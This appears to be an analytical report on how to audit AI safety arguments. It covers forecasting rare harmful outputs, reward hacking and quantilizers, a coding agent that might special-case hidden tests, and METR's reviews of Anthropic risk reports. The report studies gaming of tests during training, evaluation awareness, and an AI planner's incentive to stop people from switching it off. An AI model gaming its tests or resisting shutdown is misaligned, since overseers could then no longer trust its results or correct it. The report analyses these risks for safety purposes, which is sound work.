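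Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method by having software professionals at NASA inspect requirements documents whose defects were already known. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough. For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

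They also describe an older approach in which a tester plants defects and uses the share that people find to estimate how many real ones they missed. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which again makes the estimate too low. Exploits that an auditor plants to test a red team may have the same problem.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) shows that some flaws can be much harder to find than others. Ten AI models each searched software for 95 known security flaws in four passes. On average, a single pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in all four. If all the flaws were equally easy to find, that ratio would imply that four passes find about 99% of them. But the best model found only 65 of the 95 in four passes. All forty passes together found 84, and no model found the other 11.

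Repeated searches by one model mostly found the same flaws, which made the search look more complete than it was. Using different models helped a little. One pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 flaws on average. For T4, a second red team would be more useful if other people chose its methods and wrote its briefing. But if the second team also found nothing, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the company could use only the rule of three.

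### Forecasting from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it on another try. A tester who records only that the model refused can't distinguish a request it would answer once in 100 tries from one it would answer once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the probability that the model answers each tested request to predict failures in a much larger set of requests.

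They measured each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They then converted it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

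The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it. To forecast the riskiest of n requests, they read off the score that one in n requests should exceed.

Under this pattern, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Even if the tester has not seen a single harmful answer, they can forecast that the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have about a one in 460 chance of producing one (a logarithm of −6.1), and the riskiest of 100,000 about a one in 60 chance.

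To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that a minority of forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

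Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the chance of any harmful answer with less compute. They made the model less safe by altering its internal activity, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each one by how likely the original was to write it compared with the altered version. If the altered model writes a particular harmful answer 1% of the time and the original writes it 0.001% of the time, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

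Their results also show that one safe response is weak evidence that a model will keep responding safely. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Wording mattered even more. The same model had roughly a one in 8 million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia. Angell and colleagues had another model reword that request 25 times, without designing the rewordings as attacks, and estimated a 28% chance for the worst one. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the risk in the rest, with good results. However, they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups, which makes the forecast easier.

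In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a less favourable test. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The test covered only one behaviour and one collection of prompts, but the errors are a serious warning because they all underestimated the risk.

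Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the tested range and the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts will not show how dangerous the attacks are. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the line, which greatly reduced the error in their experiments. They also recommend checking the trained model with measurements that the training never used, because training can lower a model's risk score without making the model safer.

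Jones and colleagues did not test opponents who adapt or changes in the kind of requests users send, and both matter for the coding agent. The company could estimate how likely the agent is to special-case each task, then forecast how likely this is on the worst of 10 million tasks. But the forecast would apply only to the current agent, because each round of training changes those probabilities.

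### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Regulators of other technologies have long asked for failure rates too low to observe. Civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show by testing that complex software meets it.

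Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knew nothing about its reliability beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing as

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Before a tester can give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, they must watch it run without failure for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. If the coding agent has made 2,000 clean attempts and nothing else is known about it, the same formula gives it about a 0.02% chance of getting through 10 million episodes without finding an exploit.

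The company does have other knowledge, and a strong enough prior belief would change the answer. But Littlewood and Strigini show that the answer then depends almost entirely on that belief. Someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before the test that the system will typically last a million hours.

They looked for evidence that could justify so strong a belief. A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the eleventh is also reliable enough is 11/12, or about 92%. Running several independently written versions of a program helps, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all the evidence raises confidence but does not close a gap of several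 orders of magnitude.

Finding and fixing faults for longer does not close the gap either. In one analysed system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054 units. Testing found the most frequent faults first, so each later repair made less difference.

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods like Angell and colleagues' can estimate some probabilities in that range, but only for failures that testers know how to recognize and provoke. A safety argument that needs a failure rate of one in a billion must therefore rest mostly on the system's design.

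### Whether the numbers mislead

Some engineers distrust such figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which a team finds defects, on the grounds that nobody could trust the results. Figures from testing raise the same worry. A limit of 0.15% looks exact, and a manager who reads it in a summary probably won't ask whether the attempts were independent. Somebody may later quote it as the risk of the whole system.

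When a report says only "none found", readers tend to assume that the rate is practically zero, and they cannot tell a search of 50 attempts from one of 50,000. Kaur examined nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. Sometimes the missing number would have helped the developer. A model that does harm 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials, so a few hundred trials without harm are good evidence against a rate that high. Equally good evidence against a rate of one in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 trials.

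A report without a number seems worse than one with a number, since a reader can challenge the number and its assumptions. But it is much easier to refute a safety argument with such a number than to support one. T4 fails even if the auditor grants that all 2,000 attempts were independent, and correcting for repeated ideas only raises the limit. If the calculation had favoured the company, every assumption behind it would have needed its own evidence, starting with the assumption that the agent will search no better than the red team did.

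The company should therefore restate T4 to say that a team briefed by the people who wrote the tests made 2,000 attempts, variations on perhaps 80 ideas, and found no exploit. If those attempts were independent and the agent's were like them, this result would still be consistent with the agent finding an exploit 15,000 times during training.

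## Repairing or replacing a premise that fails

When a premise fails an audit, the developer can withdraw the claim, but can often keep a more limited one by changing the system or the wording. Five repairs cover most cases, and each adds a new premise that the auditor has to examine in the same way.

| Repair | When it is available | What it costs | New premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that no exploit exists | The possible inputs or actions are few and fully specified | Any use outside the specification | The specification matches the real system |
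| Remove the reason to search | The developer controls the rewards | Expensive supervision, and some lost ability | Nothing is still searching |
| Weaken the search | A trusted source of ordinary actions exists | The very best results | The trusted source rarely does harm |
| Limit the damage | Harm builds up slowly enough for someone to stop it | Delay and staff time | The limits hold, and people notice the harm |
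| State a budget, an expiry date and a warning sign | Somebody can measure progress in the search | Regular reviews and early replacement | The measurements track the search that matters |

### Proving that no exploit exists

If a system has few possible inputs, someone can check them all. Suppose the billing software needs a function that picks the tax rate for one line of an invoice, given one of 50 product types, one of 30 regions and one of two kinds of customer. That makes 3,000 combinations, and a computer can check the function's answers for all of them in moments. If the function passes, there is no untested case for the agent to exploit, however hard it searched.

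Engineers can sometimes narrow a task so that every case can be tested. Nobody can test every invoice, because an invoice can have any number of lines. But if engineers write the code that adds up the lines and the agent writes only the function that picks a rate for each line, an invoice with two tax rates is a series of lines that the tests already cover. The company then loses the agent's help with the rest of the task.

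The argument now depends on the table of correct rates being right. It also assumes that the function depends only on its three inputs, since a function that could read the clock might behave well until the tests were over. Some verified software has had bugs that lay outside its proofs, so the auditor should look at what the specification leaves out.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of check to rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight possible plans. The owner values the three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. The paper calls a reward hackable if it ranks one plan above another that the owner prefers. This reward does not do so for any of the 28 pairs of plans, so switching to a higher-scoring plan never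 leaves the owner worse off. However, the robot can still earn the full reward without cleaning the kitchen, so an unhackable reward does not guarantee that the job gets finished.

Small changes can break the guarantee. If the owner of a cleaning robot rewards it only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding all three rooms equally is safe if the attic's true value is 1, the bedroom's is 1.5 and the kitchen's is 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal rewards are unsafe because the robot will choose the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen.

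### Removing the reason to search

A developer can instead try to ensure that nothing looks for the exploit. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes this as a design rule for advanced AI, saying that the system and its operators should never come into conflict. Under this rule, engineers who want to keep an AI off the internet should first try to build one that would not use a connection if it had one. They should also disconnect its computers, but only as a fallback, like the containment shell around a nuclear reactor. The article warns against relying on an AI's search for a way out to fail, because the search may cover strategies the designers never imagined.

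Nobody knows how to follow this rule in general. An AI fetching coffee cannot finish once someone switches it off, so a capable planner has a reason to prevent that. If designers give it the goal that the switch exist, it still has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If they give it the goal that the switch be pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to change what people want. Arbital calls the problem open, because a general search for ways to reach a goal tends to include searches the designers do not want.

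For a system trained on rewards, the obvious approach is to find a reward that nobody can game. Skalse and colleagues proved that such rewards are rare. Suppose the cleaning robot can also act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, it earns 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns nothing but is worth 1. The worse behavior now earns more, although the same reward could not be gamed when the robot had only the eight fixed plans.

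The general argument starts with two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One is best by both the reward and the owner's values, and the other is worst by both. Mixing them in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best. Any other policy matches one point on this scale by its reward and one by its true value. If those points differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy by one measure and lower by the other, so the reward is hackable. Avoiding this requires the two points to be the same for every policy, which means the reward must rank all policies exactly as the owner would. The only exception is a reward that scores all policies equally, which gives a system nothing to learn from.

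It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. But for any finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable reward whose ranking differs from the owner's and doesn't rate every policy equally. In a finite environment, the policies with no randomness form such a list. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its developer cannot assume that this result applies.

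Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability may be too strict. It counts a reward as hackable even if training is very unlikely to reach the policies involved, and a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. They conclude that developers should restrict the available policies, limit the optimization, or use a method that doesn't optimize a reward.

The coding company could make cheating earn less reward than honest work without a perfect reward, but this would take a lot of engineers' time. In the audit of T1, special-cased programs passed 90% of the time and honest ones 50%. Suppose engineers read a random 5% of passing programs, always recognise special-casing, and replace its reward with a penalty. The penalty must be nearly eight times the normal reward for special-casing to earn less on average than honest work. If half of the 10 million attempts pass,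 the engineers will have to read 250,000 programs, which takes about 42,000 hours at ten minutes each. The company would also need a new search-dependent premise, that training will not find a form of special-casing that the engineers overlook.

### Weakening the search

A more modest aim is to do no worse than an acceptable base policy, such as typical human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimization that leaves a system with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a theorem that rules out this outcome for rewards corrected by its method. A developer can also use the base policy to limit the search directly.

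*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor. Its example is a program that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the actions a trusted source would take.

Let P(a) be the probability that the trusted source takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

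Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm from an action, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a)

The expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If the trusted source causes an expected harm of 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes an expected harm of at most 0.01. This holds even if every harmful action is in the top 1%. A program that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such bound, because that action may be one the trusted source almost never takes.

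The bound is only as reliable as the evidence about the trusted source. By the rule of three, we need a very large number of independent actions without a disaster to show that the source almost never causes one. Expected harm can also accumulate over repeated choices, so a hundred choices with an expected harm of 0.01 each can add up to 1. If the quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately, a disaster that takes three particular steps could become a million times as likely, so it is safer to rank whole plans.

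The coding company could adapt this method by using the agent as it was before the hidden-test training. About half of that agent's programs pass, and engineers found about 1% of the passing ones wrong, so roughly one program in 200 passes but is wrong. For each task, the agent writes 50 programs. If at least ten pass, the company picks one of the passing programs at random. Otherwise, an engineer does the task. On average, 0.25 of the 50 programs pass but are wrong, so the chance that the company uses a wrong program is at most 0.25/10, or 2.5%.

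This repair also makes the engineers' sample relevant again, because the company now uses the kind of programs they read. The company gives up whatever skill the training would have added, and its engineers have to do the harder tasks themselves.

### Limiting what a found exploit can do

If an exploit may still get through, the developer can limit the harm. Suppose the company sends 10,000 invoices a week and holds an invoice for inspection if the tax calculated by the new code differs by more than $50 from an independent estimate. This check alone gives little protection, because code that is wrong by $49 on every invoice would still cost the company $490,000 in the first week.

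The company therefore has staff recalculate 200 invoices from each week's batch before sending it, chosen at random after the code has finished. Each wrong invoice has a 2% chance of being checked. No matter how the code spreads its errors, on average at most 50 wrong invoices will go out before staff find one and withdraw the code. At $50 each, the expected loss is at most $2,500.

This calculation assumes that staff recognise a wrong invoice, that the code cannot influence the selection, and that the $50 limit applies to every invoice. The assumption about the limit is a "there is no way out" premise, and the company should test it as it would test a network connection. The calculation does not assume that the code is honest or that nobody will find an exploit in the tests.

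The method works for billing because the harm comes in small amounts that the company can refund. It would not work for code that could delete all the customer records at once. In that case, the company would have to deny the code permission to delete them, or not use the agent.

### Stating a budget, an expiry date and a warning sign

Sometimes a developer cannot avoid a search-dependent premise. Cryptographers are in this position because nobody has proved that the problems behind most ciphers are hard. They therefore state precisely what they assume.

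Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), states cryptographic assumptions in terms of the size of the problem, n, the time available to the attacker, t, and the probability of success, ε. For example, the assumption that factoring is hard means that no method running for at most time t can factor a random product of two n-bit primes with probability above ε. A developer can describe a safeguard the same way, by stating how long an attacker of a given skill could work on it and how likely the attacker would be to succeed.

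Naor also considers how anyone would discover that an assumption was false. He imagines a cryptographer whose new signature scheme is secure if a certain problem is hard, but assuming the problem is hard is nearly the same as assuming the scheme is secure. To avoid such circular arguments, he grades assumptions by how easily a public challenge could refute them. The assumption that factoring is hard grades well, because anyone can check a solution by multiplying the factors. It is much harder to set a challenge for an assumption if nobody can tell whether the attacker has won.

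A challenge can also miss a rare weakness. If only one number in a million were easy to factor, a challenge to factor one random number would almost never reveal it. Naor's solution is to let the solver choose from so many numbers that some are almost certainly easy to factor. A company that offers a prize for fooling its tests should likewise let contestants choose from thousands of tasks.

#### Dating a premise by factoring records

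RSA, a system for encryption and digital signatures invented in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) explains that a public contest to factor numbers of increasing size began in 1991, and that researchers use the results to recommend key lengths. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports that the organizer later closed the contest because it thought the industry understood the strength of common algorithms well enough. Researchers continued to factor the numbers after the contest closed.

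In 2020, an international team factored an 829-bit RSA number, using the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core. That record stood until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit one. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. Cognition's AI agents, called Devin, helped adapt the software to graphics processors and tune it. The main computation took about two weeks and cost an estimated $414,000. Its most expensive stage cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best previous public method.

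Extending the old trend would have predicted the premise's failure about a year too early. The factoring record rose from 768 bits in December 2009 to 829 in early 2020, or about six bits a year, and at that pace an 862-bit number would have been factored in about 2025. Instead, the record stayed at 829 bits for more than six years and then rose by 33 bits at once. Those years without a new record were weak evidence that factoring had stopped getting easier, because the gain came from better engineering that few people may have attempted.

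An older forecast of progress was also too early. In *768-bit Number Factored*, Schneier (2010) quoted the team behind the 768-bit record, who thought an academic group could factor a 1,024-bit number well within the next decade. No academic group had done so by 2020. The team's advice to phase out such keys within three or four years was still sound, because replacing a key early does far less harm than replacing it late.

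Cryptographers also choose keys long enough to stay secure if attacks improve unexpectedly. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about 2⁷⁴ operations. For 2,048-bit keys, already the recommended minimum in 2020, the usual estimate is 2¹¹², about 275 billion times as much work. A tenfold reduction in the work would remove only about three of the 38 doublings between the two estimates.

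#### Watching the wrong number

That margin protects against factoring, but users of RSA signatures need signatures that nobody can forge. Naor treats these as separate assumptions, and in September 2026 the difference became important. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) describes an attack that forges signatures without factoring the key. For 1,024-bit keys it takes about 2⁶⁵ operations instead of 2⁸⁰, and researchers carried it out in a few months on a university cluster, using code they wrote entirely without AI. For 2,048-bit keys, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2⁹⁰ operations instead of 2¹¹².

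The attacker needs temporary access to a service that signs whatever it receives without first adding the usual protective padding, so most uses of RSA are not at practical risk. One exception is Privacy Pass, which lets people prove that they are legitimate users without identifying themselves. An attacker would have to request about 2⁴³ tokens, roughly what Cloudflare handles in a day. Most versions of Privacy Pass change their keys regularly, which limits the time for an attack. Because the attack doesn't involve factoring, anyone tracking only factoring records would have had no warning of it.

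The stated budget should also include the number of targets the attacker has. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents found a way to factor many 1,024-bit keys together, which makes each additional key about 30 times cheaper to factor than before. A budget worked out for one key would make a company with thousands of keys seem much safer than it is.

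The record of a failed search should include how hard the searchers tried. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in two ciphers. In their published prompts, quoted in Willison (2026), they complained that the models assumed the task was impossible and did not try. More pushing turned up weaknesses in both ciphers, though none had any practical effect. A report of the early attempts alone would have made the ciphers look stronger than they were.

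CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, calls for AI developers to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. Anthropic had found an attack on some of the mathematical problems behind newer ciphers. The attack is far too slow to use, but the computation it requires grows much more slowly than experts expected as one part of the problem gets larger. CIRG recommends combining ciphers that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace any one of them quickly. Without a replacement available, a developer gains little from setting an expiry date.

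#### How fast attack skills rise

AI safety cases have no single measure as clear as the size of a factored number. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Two months later, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which shows how hard it can be to judge progress.

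It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organizations may have found more mainly because they searched more. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

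A developer should set separate expiry dates for the premise that attackers will not find a flaw and the premise that they cannot exploit one they know about. The dates should also allow for sudden jumps in model capability. If the trend suggests that a safeguard will last 12 months, a model seven months ahead of that trend leaves only five months, and one 13 months ahead leaves none. Reviewing the premises whenever a stronger model appears is safer than relying on dates alone.

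### The repaired hidden-test argument

The company cannot save its original argument, because no feasible amount of testing could establish that the agent will not find an exploit in 10 million training episodes (see the calculation for T4). It therefore gives up training the agent on the hidden tests. It uses the earlier version of the agent, chooses at random among its passing programs, and checks 200 invoices a week.

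| Original premise | Repaired premise | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Code that passes the hidden tests does what was asked, with rare exceptions | At most one in 200 of the programs that this version writes for billing tasks passes the tests but is wrong | Engineers find a higher rate in a new random sample each month |
| T2: The agent does not know how the grader works | The agent does not know the invoices and answers now in the tests, which the company replaces every week | A program contains answers to particular test invoices |
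| T3: The agent cannot reach the test files | The files are on a separate machine, and an automatic check before each task fails to open them from the agent's account | A program returns a false answer that the company planted in the files |
| T4: A red team made 2,000 attempts and found no way to pass without doing the task | Outsiders who know the design and have three months to try cannot get an error of more than $50 past the hold on invoices | Somebody claims the prize |

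T1 is now a claim about how often something happens, which engineers can check by reading programs. It is still uncertain. If the true rate were one in 100, the 2.5% limit would rise to 5%. When a function has few enough inputs, the company checks every case and doesn't need T1.

T2 and T3 now support T1, because a program that copied the stored answers could pass without being correct. The planted false answer helps with the weakest part of T3, the assumption that the company knows where every copy of the files is. A program that returns that answer has almost certainly used a copy, even if nobody knows which one. The grader has to ignore the invoice with the planted answer when it scores the programs.

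T4 has changed the most. The company no longer claims that its tests have no exploit, so the outsiders try to break the limit on damage instead. If they fail, the result is still a failed search, but one with a stated budget. The company repeats the contest whenever it changes the hold or a much stronger model appears.

The original argument also assumed that the agent would behave with users as it did during grading. The company now puts every real billing task through the same selection, so somebody has to write tests for each one. If a program passes and then behaves differently in use, the weekly check limits the loss.

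The conclusion that survives is much narrower:

*For the next six months, or until the company changes the agent, its tools or the tax rules, an average of at most 2.5% of the billing tasks it gives this version of the agent will end in a program that passes the tests but is wrong. Each such program will cost an average of at most $2,500 in wrong invoices before the company withdraws it.*

For 40 tasks, that means about one wrong program and a loss of about $2,500 at most, on average. The company can compare those figures with the mistakes its own engineers make and decide whether the agent is worth using. It can no longer claim that the agent learns to do what it is asked. If the company later wants the skill that hidden-test training would add, it will need a new argument for the trained agent.

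## Judging whether the audit was good enough

The coding company's finance director now has to decide whether to rely on the repaired argument. She did not carry out the audit and cannot repeat it, so she has to assume that the auditors found any premise that would undermine the claim. This assumption is also a search-dependent premise. If the auditors report no remaining problems, their search found no more bad premises, and she needs to know how hard they looked and whether they would have recognised one.

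### A checklist for accepting an audit

| Question | Reason to accept | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | People who neither built the system nor wrote its tests | The team that wrote the argument, or a firm that hopes for repeat business |
| What could they see? | Raw results, the full argument, and staff who could answer questions | A summary that the developer prepared |
| What could they publish? | Their whole conclusion, with a note of anything the developer removed | Only what the developer approved, with no record of the changes |
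| Which premises did they test? | A list that separates tested premises from those they only discussed | "We reviewed the safeguards" |
| What did they leave open? | Named doubts, each with its effect on the decision | No doubts, or dozens with no sign of which ones matter |
| What would reopen the audit? | A date, and an event that a named person watches for | "We will keep this under review" |

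Few audits pass on every row. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that critics questioned METR's independence because they worried that it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. A reviewer that needs a company to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism.

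The right to publish matters even when the developer does not interfere. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut any part of the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before anyone else reads it, and no outsider could tell. Disclosing what was left out helps a reader more than simply asserting independence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims and had set a high bar for contesting redactions.

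Auditors have tested a premise only if they did something that could have shown it to be false. For T3, they could run a program that tries to open the test files from the agent's account. If they only interviewed the engineer who set the permissions, they have not tested T3. Some premises can't be tested, and the finance director should treat those as unverified claims by the developer.

### Signs that an audit has gone wrong

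Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The finance director can't observe this bias directly, but she can check which side the auditors' mistakes favour. In a review published in May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which helped Anthropic's argument. One slip like that is probably an accident. If an audit contains five slips, luck alone would make all five favour the developer only about 3% of the time.

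It is also a bad sign if nothing surprised the auditors. People who publish a result they did not expect have probably been following the evidence. For example, METR's team reported that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* they had not expected.

Auditors may also test only an easier version of a premise. Suppose a developer's premise is that a filter stops attackers who know how it works, but the auditors tried a list of published attacks. The finance director can catch this by writing the premise above a description of the test and comparing who the attacker is, what budget they have and what they know. The director can use the same comparison when the premise is that a model behaves well in real use, to check whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested.

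Comparing successive versions of a safety argument can reveal conclusions that stayed the same after losing support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that Anthropic conceded objections in its August 2026 report without changing its conclusions. Keeping a conclusion can be justified if the argument had more support than it needed, but the developer should then be able to name the remaining evidence for it, and should usually be less confident than before.

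*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pathological coherence" for a safety case that is coherent because somebody has suppressed what did not fit. It suggests checking whether the case's writers acknowledged a doubt in one place and neutralised it everywhere else, whether they smoothed over an expert's dissent, and whether the case works only because they narrowed the boundary of the system. The hidden-test argument also held up because its claim was narrowed, which is legitimate as long as the company narrows its use of the agent to match.

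### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the argument. METR published four more reviews in 2026.

| Review | Subject | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
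|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several weak steps, and tests that the model may have recognised |
| May | Research automated by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| October | Misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
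| November | Automated AI research by models in use on July 15 | Agreed that the risk was low | Those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold already |

For the March review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, including five passages that it withheld from the public. METR worried most about evaluation awareness, which might have made the alignment tests less sensitive. It had also seen minor misbehaviour that those tests missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

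The May review is the clearest case of a reviewer accepting a conclusion but rejecting the argument for it. METR pointed out that Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most tests of autonomous work. Even if those 16 had been a random sample and had all given the same answer, about one employee in six could have disagreed. METR also criticised the survey's framing and its coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had found people's answers to such surveys unreliable. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research.

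METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, namely its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

A reviewer who accepts a safety argument's conclusion should still correct any flawed reasoning, just as a teacher should correct a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The pupil's answer is right, but the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. A developer is likely to reuse its argument for the next model, and the evidence that persuaded METR came too late to justify releasing this one. Anyone who accepts a conclusion despite a flawed argument should write down the evidence they relied on, so that nobody later cites their agreement as approval of the argument.

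In October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. That is an "it is not able" premise, which weakens as models become more capable. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so a reassuring result from those methods is weak evidence.

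The November review is relevant to how long that premise will last. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this point. But the threshold is well inside METR's range, and METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models might already have crossed it.

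This is consistent with METR's view that the risk was low, because Anthropic set the threshold as an early warning. It planned to make its models harder to steal and monitor its own development more closely by the time it reached that threshold. A board member who read only that the risk was low would miss the finding that those precautions might already be due.

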